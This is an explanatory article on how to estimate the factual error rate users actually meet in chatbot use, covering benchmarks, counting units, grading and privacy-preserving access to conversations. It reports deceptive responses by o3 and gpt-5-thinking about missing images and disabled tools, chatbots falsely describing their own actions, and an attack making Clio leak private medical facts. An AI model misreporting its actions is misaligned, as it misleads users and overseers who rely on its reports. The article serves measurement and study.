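# Estimating the error rate users actually experience in everyday chatbot use

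## Why a benchmark score does not tell users how often they are misinformed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text how to produce more of it. This process doesn't guarantee truth, and a chatbot can state something false as fluently and confidently as something true. AI papers call such an error a hallucination. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), so it matters how common errors are. Developers usually measure this with a benchmark score, the result a model gets on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Users instead need to know what share of the answers people actually receive contain something false.

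A model's error rate on a benchmark can be far from its error rate in everyday use, and both figures can be right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the GPT-5 models, gives both kinds of figure for gpt-5-thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the model had a hallucination rate of 40% without web access. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, 4.5% of its claims were wrong.

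The two percentages differ partly because they count different things. A claim is one statement in an answer that someone can check and find true or false. A response is one reply by the chatbot, and it may contain no claims (a limerick, for example), one, or dozens. The 40% is a share of questions, each of which asks for a single fact, while the 4.5% is a share of claims, several of which usually come from the same response. If a response makes eight claims and one is false, its claim-level error rate is 12.5%, but the user has still received a response with an error. The grader, either a person or, more often now, another model, decides what is false. Production traffic is the conversations that real users have with a released product, as opposed to test runs.

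### What SimpleQA tests

OpenAI built SimpleQA to be hard to answer and easy to mark. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), human trainers wrote questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Typical questions ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, or on what day a Carrie Underwood album went gold. While writing each question, the trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two trainers disagreed. The finished set has 4,326 questions.

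The rule about wrong answers inflates the error rate the most. Suppose trainers write 1,000 questions, and a model always gets 900 of them right and 100 wrong. The rule removes the 900, so the error rate rises from 10% on all 1,000 questions to 100% on the remaining 100, even though the model has not changed. The true inflation is smaller, because real models' answers vary between attempts and newer models differ from the ones used to screen the questions, but the rule still raises the error rate.

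A ChatGPT-based grader then marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it. The third grade matters a good deal, as OpenAI's GPT-5 figures show (the last column is what remains after the two published rates):

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-main (the fast model) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
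| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI o3 (older) | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong nearly three times as often because it guesses where the newer model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this pair to argue that accuracy-only leaderboards reward guessing. The error rate matters more to users than accuracy does, but many published scores omit it.

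Later benchmarks still favor hard questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed the original SimpleQA questions and found that they mostly tested niche knowledge, with 119 asking for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions, better balanced by topic and meant for models without search, but they too preferred questions that leading models got wrong. The FACTS Parametric test, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that users care about and then keeps the ones that were hard for a set of open-source models. Selecting hard questions is sensible for comparing models, because a test they all pass can't distinguish between them, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often users encounter errors.

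### Which questions people ask

Most chatbot requests are very different from quiz questions. A study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers covered about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations up to June 2025. Information-seeking made up 24% of use, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. The largest category was practical guidance, such as how-to advice, at 28.3% of chats, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

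Many requests lead to replies with no factual claims to check. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants an output, such as a rewritten email) and expressing (the user just shares a view or feeling). A reply to "I'm so tired today" may contain no claim. Counting such replies in the total lowers the error rate, though nobody is better informed. An analyst can instead count only fact-bearing responses, which contain at least one claim.

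The mix of requests also varies by product and place. In the conversations behind *ShareChat* (2025), information-seeking accounts for 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, a search-oriented chatbot, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Health and wellness is central to personal use in all four countries studied in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) (India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations and found that those with an Australian subject often involved local laws, regulators and public services. The right answer to a question about tenancy law depends on where the tenant lives and may change next year. SimpleQA deliberately excludes such questions. Google raised the same objection when outsiders used SimpleQA to test AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A spokesperson said in TechRepublic's *Google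 AI Overviews* that the test "doesn’t reflect what people are actually searching on Google."

Error rates measured on real conversations still do not show how often users are misinformed if the conversations were chosen for difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factuality tests on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. It warns that the resulting error rates are expected to be far higher than the true production rate and should not be read as estimates of it.

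### Product settings

Web search greatly reduces errors. Without it, o3 got 46% of SimpleQA wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that o3 got 4.6% wrong with browsing on. Some of those remaining errors may come from the test itself, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. Search alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between gpt-5-thinking's two figures, even if the questions were equally hard.

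The o3 results also show that a benchmark can make a model look more reliable than it is in use. On the production-like prompts, with browsing on, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The comparison is rough, because the graders differ and a ChatGPT reply offers more chances to go wrong than a one-fact answer. Still, the benchmark error rate of 4.6% would have been a far too optimistic guide to everyday reliability. Wei and colleagues leave open whether skill at short answers carries over to long ones full of facts.

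The memory setting also matters, because a benchmark question is normally asked in an empty conversation, whereas a chatbot with memory may use details from earlier chats. Those details can supply context the user forgot to give, but they can also carry an old mistake into a new answer. The setting varies even within one company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses and acts on the user's behalf, with memory switched off as a security measure.

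The model that answers a user may also not be the one that was tested. At launch, GPT-5 had a router that chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each message, and a mini version took over once users reached their limits. The table above shows how much could depend on that choice. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing some queries to the reasoning model for users on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*. As of late 2026 those users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while GPT-6 Astra powers only the "Pro" setting in chat, which Plus subscribers also lack, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. An excellent score for Astra therefore describes few people's ordinary chats. Google also chooses the model for AI Overviews by type of query and sometimes uses a lighter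 one, according to DigitalToday's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10 answers*.

Users often cannot tell which model they are using. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" has three e's (it has four) and identifies its underlying model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case.

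### Long conversations

A SimpleQA question gives the model everything it needs in one message, whereas people tend to reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, first with full instructions up front and then with the same instructions spread over several turns of a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models tended to guess at missing details early, commit to an answer and then fail to recover when later messages showed the guess was wrong.

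The cause of this drop is disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which estimates the drop at about 30%, attributes it to a mismatch between what users say and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention explicit recovered much of the loss. The simulated users in the original test were also unusually passive and did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas many real people would. Both papers give good reason to expect more errors in long conversations, but they measure success at tasks rather than the rate of false claims, so they don't show how many more.

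### Vague and mistaken questions

SimpleQA's trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". Ordinary users don't word their questions this carefully. They leave out the country or the year, forget to attach the photo, or ask a question with a false premise, such as why Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one. The right reply is to point out the problem or ask for what is missing.

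Models are much worse at handling bad questions than their scores on clean questions suggest. The GPT-5 card reports that on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of vague, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking held back in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time. These tests contain only bad questions, so their percentages, like SimpleQA's, do not measure everyday error rates. How much such questions add to the errors users meet depends on how often users ask them. But a benchmark made only of well-formed questions leaves out this source of error, and to that extent it understates the risk.

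### Change over time

OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so the app no longer offers the model behind the 40% and 4.5% figures. In August 2026 the company changed the default models again. It said that on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users. The improvement may well be large, but the announcement gives no starting rate, so readers can't work out how often errors still occur. A 62% cut would take a 20% error rate down to 7.6%, or a 5% rate down to 1.9%.

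A fixed benchmark also can't keep up with changes in the world. SimpleQA's questions have fixed answers that were available by the end of 2023. OpenAI's own example of an everyday question, in the same August announcement, is whether a cyclist can ride across San Francisco after work today without getting soaked. The correct answer applies to only one evening, so no fixed answer key can contain it. The uses people make of chatbots change too. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that making and analysing media grew to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

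### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of the error rate users experience has to start from their actual conversations. Making the estimate takes six steps, and a mistake in an early step makes the results of every later step unreliable.

1. Define the rate. The analyst decides whether to count claims or responses, how serious an error must be to count, and whether replies without claims belong in the total.
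2. Gain access to conversations. The company that runs a chatbot holds its production traffic, and people put private things into it, so outsiders mostly have to work with chats that users have donated or made public.
3. Draw a sample. Exclusions for privacy, language or account type leave a sampling frame, the set of conversations from which a sample can come, and the result applies to that set only.
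4. Judge the answers. A grader will miss some errors and flag some correct responses, so the analyst also has to measure the grader's own mistakes and correct for them.
5. Weight the errors. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a medicine each count as one error until someone gives more weight to the answers that people act on.
6. Report the rate with its margin of error, along with the dates, the product, the models that answered and whether search was on.

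## Choosing what to count

The same batch of conversations can give an error rate of 2% or of more than 80%, depending on what the analyst counts. Four rates matter here.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Claim-level | false claims ÷ claims checked |
| Response-level | responses with at least one error ÷ responses checked |
| Conversation-level | conversations with at least one erroneous response ÷ conversations checked |
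| User-level, over a period | users who received at least one erroneous response ÷ users active in the period |

The claim-level rate is good for comparing models, because it doesn't penalise answers for being long. The response-level rate is more useful to a reader who can't tell which of an answer's claims is false. The user-level rate is closest to what people want to know, which is whether the chatbot has misled them this month.

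### From claims to responses

Suppose every claim has the same chance p of being false, and one false claim makes the next neither likelier nor less likely to be false. A single claim is then true with probability 1 − p, and all k claims in a response are true with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 13% of responses with seven claims contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 0.13). Seven is realistic because OpenAI counted an average of 5.9 to 7.7 correct claims per response, depending on the model, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT use. With 20 claims the rate would be 33%, so a chatbot can look worse per response simply because it writes more.

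Real errors cluster, which violates the formula's assumption that they are independent. If 100 responses contain seven claims each and 14 of the 700 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 2%. The response-level rate depends on where the false claims fall. It is 14% if they are in 14 different responses, but only 2% if they make up every claim in two responses. The formula gives 13%, near the top of this range, because independent errors would be spread across many responses.

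Errors cluster partly because models are much more accurate on some subjects than others. If nine responses in ten are free of errors and the tenth, on an obscure subject, has a claim-level error rate of 20%, the overall claim-level rate is still 2%, but only about 8% of responses contain an error.

An early mistake can also lead to later ones. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a case in which an expert asked a system about "BVI noise". The system expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then consistently and plausibly discussed the wrong kind of physics.

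Several experiments have tried to measure this effect. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models on queries that each contained five related questions. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next question fell from 45% to 24%. The models also got 51% of the first-listed questions right but only 30% of the fifth, so p isn't constant even within an answer.

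Hard topics may explain some of that pattern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, with higher ratios in larger models. The ratio fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 when the comparison included only responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least something about the topic. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which an early wrong fact was replaced with the right one and the model continued from there. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the first fact being wrong can't fully explain them.

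At low error rates, moderate snowballing barely changes the response-level rate. If the claim-level rate is 2% and a false claim makes the next one 2.85 times as likely to be false, the response-level rate drops only from 13.2% to 12.8%. Much stronger clustering, with half of all false claims followed immediately by another, would lower it to about 8%. These experiments used models that err far more often than current products, so their ratios can't be assumed to hold for those products. It is safer to measure both rates from the same graded responses than to calculate one from the other.

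### From responses to users

The same reasoning applies to conversations. If 13% of fact-bearing responses contain an error and a conversation has four of them, the chance of at least one error is about 43%, assuming errors are independent. Clustering probably lowers this figure too, since the four responses usually share a topic. The analyst must also decide whether to count an error that the chatbot corrects a turn later. It should count because the user did receive it, perhaps with a note of how many errors the chatbot later corrected.

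Conversations are an awkward unit, though, because some people keep one chat going for months while others open a new one for each question. The error rate per conversation will differ between them even if they ask the same things.

The error rate per user depends most on how many replies each person receives. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, according to Search Engine Journal, or roughly 26 each. If, for illustration, half the replies make factual claims and 13% of those replies contain an error, the average user receives 1.7 erroneous replies a week. Someone who receives 13 replies with factual claims has an 84% chance of getting at least one with an error. The same product can therefore have an error rate of 2% per claim and 84% per user per week.

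The 84% is too high as an estimate for all users, because use is very uneven. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, collected full chat histories from 1,252 people and found a mean of 162 conversations per person but a median of only 60. A few heavy users raise the mean, so the typical person meets fewer errors than the mean suggests. Users also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The user-level rate can therefore rise even if the chatbot's accuracy stays the same.

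### Which responses belong in the total

A response-level rate can cover all responses or only fact-bearing ones. If f is the fact-bearing share, the two are linked by

rate over all responses = f × rate over fact-bearing responses

If 13% of fact-bearing responses contain an error, the error rate over all responses is about 10% when 75% of responses are fact-bearing, and under 7% when 50% are.

Studies of what people ask for give a rough idea of f. The largest, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), from OpenAI and Harvard, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of use within a year. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By intent, 49% of messages were classed as asking, 40%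 as doing and 11% as expressing.

Newer data look broadly similar. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's histories, which run to February 2026, practical guidance was 28.8% of conversations, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5% and technical help 8.5%. Their participants did paid online micro-work, so they don't represent their countries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still ranks guidance, writing and information-seeking as the top uses, and reports that people are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as outside it. OpenAI's figures leave out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI notes.

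Other products have quite different mixes. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that information inquiry and content refinement make up almost 60% of prompts on M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, while informal exchange or entertainment makes up a little over 2%. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Among the least active users, creative writing was 3.5% of conversations on Bing Copilot and 21.6% in WildChat. An error rate across all responses from one of these sources would be a poor estimate for the other, even if the same model had written every reply.

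These studies classify messages by what users want, but a reply can contain factual claims whatever the user wanted. So the finding that about half of ChatGPT messages are "asking" doesn't mean that about half of replies contain factual claims. A polished email may add no new facts, while a cover letter may include a qualification the applicant never earned. Code isn't a claim, but the explanation beside it usually contains several.

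Emotional conversations contain facts too. One of the four-country study's two authors read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country, using a somewhat looser definition of the term than OpenAI's. Nearly all included a request for information, advice or a task. One person, for example, listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated emotional-support chats with nine models. When the models had no outside tools, 52% to 82% of their replies contained factual claims, depending on the model.

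Someone therefore has to read the replies to find f. The error rate over fact-bearing responses is the better measure of reliability, because it doesn't fall just because more requests call for replies without facts. The rate over all responses shows how often a reply of any kind misinforms its reader. If a publisher reports f and the rate over fact-bearing responses, readers can calculate the rate over all responses.

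### Which faults count as errors

Some errors are easy to classify. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system, though NASA's records show earlier ones. Analysts can reasonably disagree about how to classify many other faults.

**Unsupported claims.** A claim may lack support without being false. Sui and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it can't be traced to the user or to a tool, so even a correct guess about the local weather would count. On one of the test sets Chakrabarti used, claims that the evidence contradicted were grouped with claims it never mentioned. On public benchmarks, OpenAI had its grader mark each claim true, false or unsure. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites the view that a statement which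 sources neither support nor contradict need not be an error. Counting all such claims as false would inflate the error rate with true statements that nobody wrote down, while dropping them would understate the rate for a chatbot that invents details too obscure to check. They belong in a separate "unverified" share.

There is a stronger case for counting bad citations as errors. If the chatbot links to a page that doesn't support the claim, the claim may still be true, but the chatbot has misrepresented its source. Graders easily miss these errors. In the *Expert Schema* study, experts rarely caught false citation details, and one caught them only after noticing mistakes in their own name.

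**Major and minor errors.** One reason to count only major errors is that a wrong middle initial matters far less than a wrong dose. A reason to count both is that the line between them is a matter of judgment, and a lenient grader can lower the rate by moving it. OpenAI's claim-level rate includes minor errors, while its response-level rate counts only responses with a major one. If errors were independent, o3's claim-level rate would imply some error in about 70% of its responses, but its published response-level rate is 22.0%. The stricter definition and the clustering of errors within responses both lower that figure, and their effects can't be separated using the published averages. Reporting major and total errors at both levels would make this possible. Errors can also be weighted by severity later.

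An outdated answer should count as an error, even if it was correct when the model was trained. A chatbot that names a former minister as the current one has misinformed the user. But graders must judge each answer by the facts on the day the user received it. If they check old chats against today's web, they will mark correct answers wrong.

An error count that ignores harmful omissions would miss some of the most dangerous answers. For example, an answer can recommend ibuprofen and get every stated fact right, but fail to warn someone who takes blood thinners. Omissions don't belong in a claim-level rate because they aren't claims. Almost any answer omits something, so a workable rule is to count omissions at the response level, separately from other errors, and only when a competent adviser would have thought the missing warning essential.

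SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as wrong even if it is hedged, so a model can't lower its error rate by adding "I think" to everything. The rule is harsh when a chatbot says "probably 1987, but check", because the user has been given fair warning. "I don't know" is a separate case because it makes no claim about the subject. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has proposed that benchmarks penalise wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. An estimate for everyday use should count a wrong claim in full if it comes with only a routine disclaimer, but could group it separately if the chatbot gave a specific warning about that claim.

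**False reports of the chatbot's own actions.** "I've checked the latest prices" is a factual claim, and a user may act on it. If such a claim is false, it should count as an error wherever a log shows what the chatbot did. The grader needs that log because a web search can't settle the question. OpenAI measures these statements separately, as deception. When its researchers disabled browsing tools or made them return error codes, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. Like the results for missing images, these are not everyday rates.

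Fiction that the user asked for should not count as error. A story about a city on Venus, for example, makes no false claims about the real planet. The exemption should cover only what the user asked the chatbot to invent. If the chatbot adds a note on Venus's actual temperature, that note should be checked like any other claim. An invented qualification in a cover letter also counts as an error, because the applicant didn't ask the chatbot to make up credentials.

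A published rate needs to state these choices along with the source of the responses. A usable figure should be able to fill every blank in this sentence:

> During [period], X% of [claims, responses, conversations or users] in [product, plan and settings] had [kinds of error counted]. The analyst sampled from [all responses, or only those that make factual claims] using [sampling method].

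## Getting access to conversations while protecting privacy

People outside the company that runs a chatbot can study its conversations only if the company, a court or the users share them. Most ways of sharing remove something a fact-checker needs.

### Who can see the conversations

The developer has access to the most conversations, but its own researchers often work with a filtered part of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied how OpenAI's models behave in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations, dated August 2025 to March 2026, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' chats, Enterprise accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their system could not process. An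 error rate for this sample would therefore not show how often ChatGPT misreads an uploaded contract.

Contractors may see conversations too. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation matters because hiring people to check answers is an obvious way to measure errors.

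Courts can order a company to hand over chats as evidence, and regulators can demand data under some laws, but independent researchers mostly need the company to invite them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes what the company believes was the first arrangement of its kind, in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. None of them saw a raw conversation. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups were free to publish unflattering results.

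### Removing identifiers

The simplest protection is to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details before anyone reads the text. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses the same 1,252 donated ChatGPT histories as the four-country study described earlier. Software replaced identifying details in the 202,590 conversations with generic labels such as PERSON and LOCATION as soon as the files arrived.

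Filtering out personal information protects people from a casual reader, but filters miss some of it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that researchers found personal information in WildChat, a public collection of chats, after its creators had scrubbed it, and that the creators then removed more. A chat can also identify someone without naming them, since a job, a small town and a rare illness may be enough together.

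### Letting a model read and reporting only totals

A second approach keeps human readers away from the text altogether. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the process has four main steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
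2. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The analyst sees only the groups and their sizes. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

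Clio has succeeded with topics, but that does not show it can count errors. Anthropic says in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it never validated Clio on questions about the model's own behavior, and it strongly advises against using Clio's groups to measure how often a behavior occurs. If Claude is asked to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" for lacking a hedge. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups.

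A fixed question would work better. Claude could mark each response as "contains a false claim", "contains none" or "makes no claims", and the tool could tally the marks. But outside researchers can't open the conversations to check whether a mark was right, so Anthropic's partners tried out their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose chats they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. A grader for factual errors could fail in the same way, so its sensitivity and specificity on public chats may not hold for private ones.

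OpenAI's automated graders are closer to what is needed to count errors. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking label the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including deceiving the user about tool use, and published only the totals. The same setup could count factual errors if the grader could look things up.

Clio's protections carry no formal guarantee because they depend on a model following instructions, such as a prompt not to include any proper nouns. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attack on a local copy of Clio could make it leak private medical facts despite its layered safeguards, though Anthropic considers such attacks impractical against its live system.

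### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person. The idea is to add enough random noise that the result would look much the same with or without that person's data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results. A procedure M is differentially private if

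Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one record makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A δ above zero allows a small chance that this limit fails.

Suppose an analyst wants to publish how many responses in a sample contain an error, and each user adds at most one response. One user can then change the count by at most 1. To satisfy the definition, the analyst adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 responses when ε = 1. If the size of the sample is public, the effect on the error rate is easy to work out:

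| Responses in the group | Privacy noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary sampling error if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.03 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

The noise is negligible for the whole sample. For a subgroup of 50, such as questions about one medicine, it adds meaningful error, though less than the small sample size does. Together they give a standard error of about 5.1 points.

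The noise grows quickly if the analyst relaxes the conditions. If one user can contribute 20 responses, the noise must be 20 times as large, or 0.57 points in a sample of 5,000. Publishing many overlapping breakdowns also requires more noise in each, because they share one privacy budget. If ten breakdowns each get ε = 0.1, the noise in a group of 50 is 28 points, which makes the figure useless. Groups that don't overlap, such as users grouped by country, don't have to split the budget.

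Taking one response per user keeps the noise low, but it gives heavy users too little weight in a rate meant to cover all responses. Weighting their responses more heavily would correct this but require more noise.

Differential privacy degrades detailed descriptions far more than counts. Liu and colleagues built a differentially private version of Clio and compared its topics with those from a non-private version. Coverage of the topics fell from 0.723 at their loosest privacy setting to 0.078 at their strictest, and the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. Their guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and they leave protecting a user with many conversations as an open problem. An overall error rate requires only counts, so it suits differential privacy much better than a survey of what people talk about.

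The guarantee covers only what the analyst publishes. A person or model still has to read the chats to grade them, and adding noise to the final figure does not protect those chats from a careless employee or a breach.

### Panels and donated histories

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people who choose to share their data. Other researchers ask people to download their chat history and donate it. People in Europe can download it through their legal right to see the data a company holds about them.

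Donated chat histories can be excellent for fact-checking. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the histories recorded when each message was sent and which model answered, so a grader could judge an answer by what was true that day and attribute any error to the right model. Donors could also include the files they had uploaded. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with records of the web searches behind the answers. Those records would help a grader tell whether the chatbot misreported a page or repeated a mistake already on it.

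Consent protects the donor better than it protects other people mentioned in the chats. Someone who donates a chat about a sister's divorce has not asked the sister. A donation can also be hard to withdraw. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that a breach was still possible and that the researchers could not delete a history later on request, because they kept no link between donors and their data. The lack of a link also protects donors' identities.

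Many people also decline to share their conversations. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible participants (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. Those who refused may well have had more sensitive conversations.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers can study two large public collections of conversations without needing a company's permission. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gathered chats from a free website where visitors could try and compare models.

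| | WildChat (first full release) | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; almost half the chats are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model |
| Consent | An agreement, then a pop-up about publication | The website's terms of use |
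| Personal data | Software removed names, contact details, card numbers and web links | The researchers tried to remove whole conversations that contained it |

The two ways of handling personal data cause different problems for fact-checking. WildChat keeps the conversation but may remove a name or link that a grader needs, and nobody can check a citation without the link. LMSYS-Chat-1M removes whole conversations, probably including many in which people asked about their own lives, but leaves the text of the rest unchanged.

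WildChat and LMSYS also have different terms. WildChat's users had to agree twice, the second time specifically to publication. A later version of WildChat, with conversations up to July 2025, has an open licence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used only the part from before September 2024 because traffic after that had huge, irregular spikes. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), the LMSYS licence prohibits users of the data from trying to identify people or passing the data to third parties.

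Neither collection can give a current error rate, because old models wrote the answers. But an auditor can put the same questions to a current model, and Williams and colleagues found that WildChat gave rough but informative predictions of misbehavior in ChatGPT.

### Why fact-checking is harder to do privately

Fact-checkers often need the names in a conversation, even though analysts studying what people talk about can work without them. Suppose a user asks whether a particular doctor at a small-town clinic still treats Crohn's disease, and the chatbot says yes. After de-identification, the answer reads "Yes, PERSON at ORGANIZATION in LOCATION treats Crohn's disease," and the grader can't tell whether it is true. The same problem arises when a filter removes the date of a contract, or when the developer leaves out the document that the chatbot summarized.

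The lost claims concern local and personal matters, which are harder to look up than general knowledge and which chatbots probably get wrong more often. An error rate based on the remaining claims is therefore likely to be too low. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's protections may also hide discussions of some public figures.

Keeping the details creates a different problem, because a grader checking the claim about the doctor has to search the web for the doctor, the town and the disease, which tells the search company what somebody was asking. One search may reveal little, but the company could piece together a person's situation from ten searches about the same conversation. Sending passages to an outside search engine or grading model could also break promises made to users. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, for example, commits to not sharing raw donated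 histories with third parties. The LMSYS licence raises the same difficulty.

The safest solution is to grade the response on the developer's own servers before removing the identifiers, and release only the verdict. The grader can search a stored copy of the web, ideally from the day of the conversation, instead of using a live search engine. If a live search is necessary, the grader can search only for the claim and leave out everything about the user. That would hide a user's age and symptoms in a question about a drug, but it would not help much when the claim itself is about a private person.

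### The legal position

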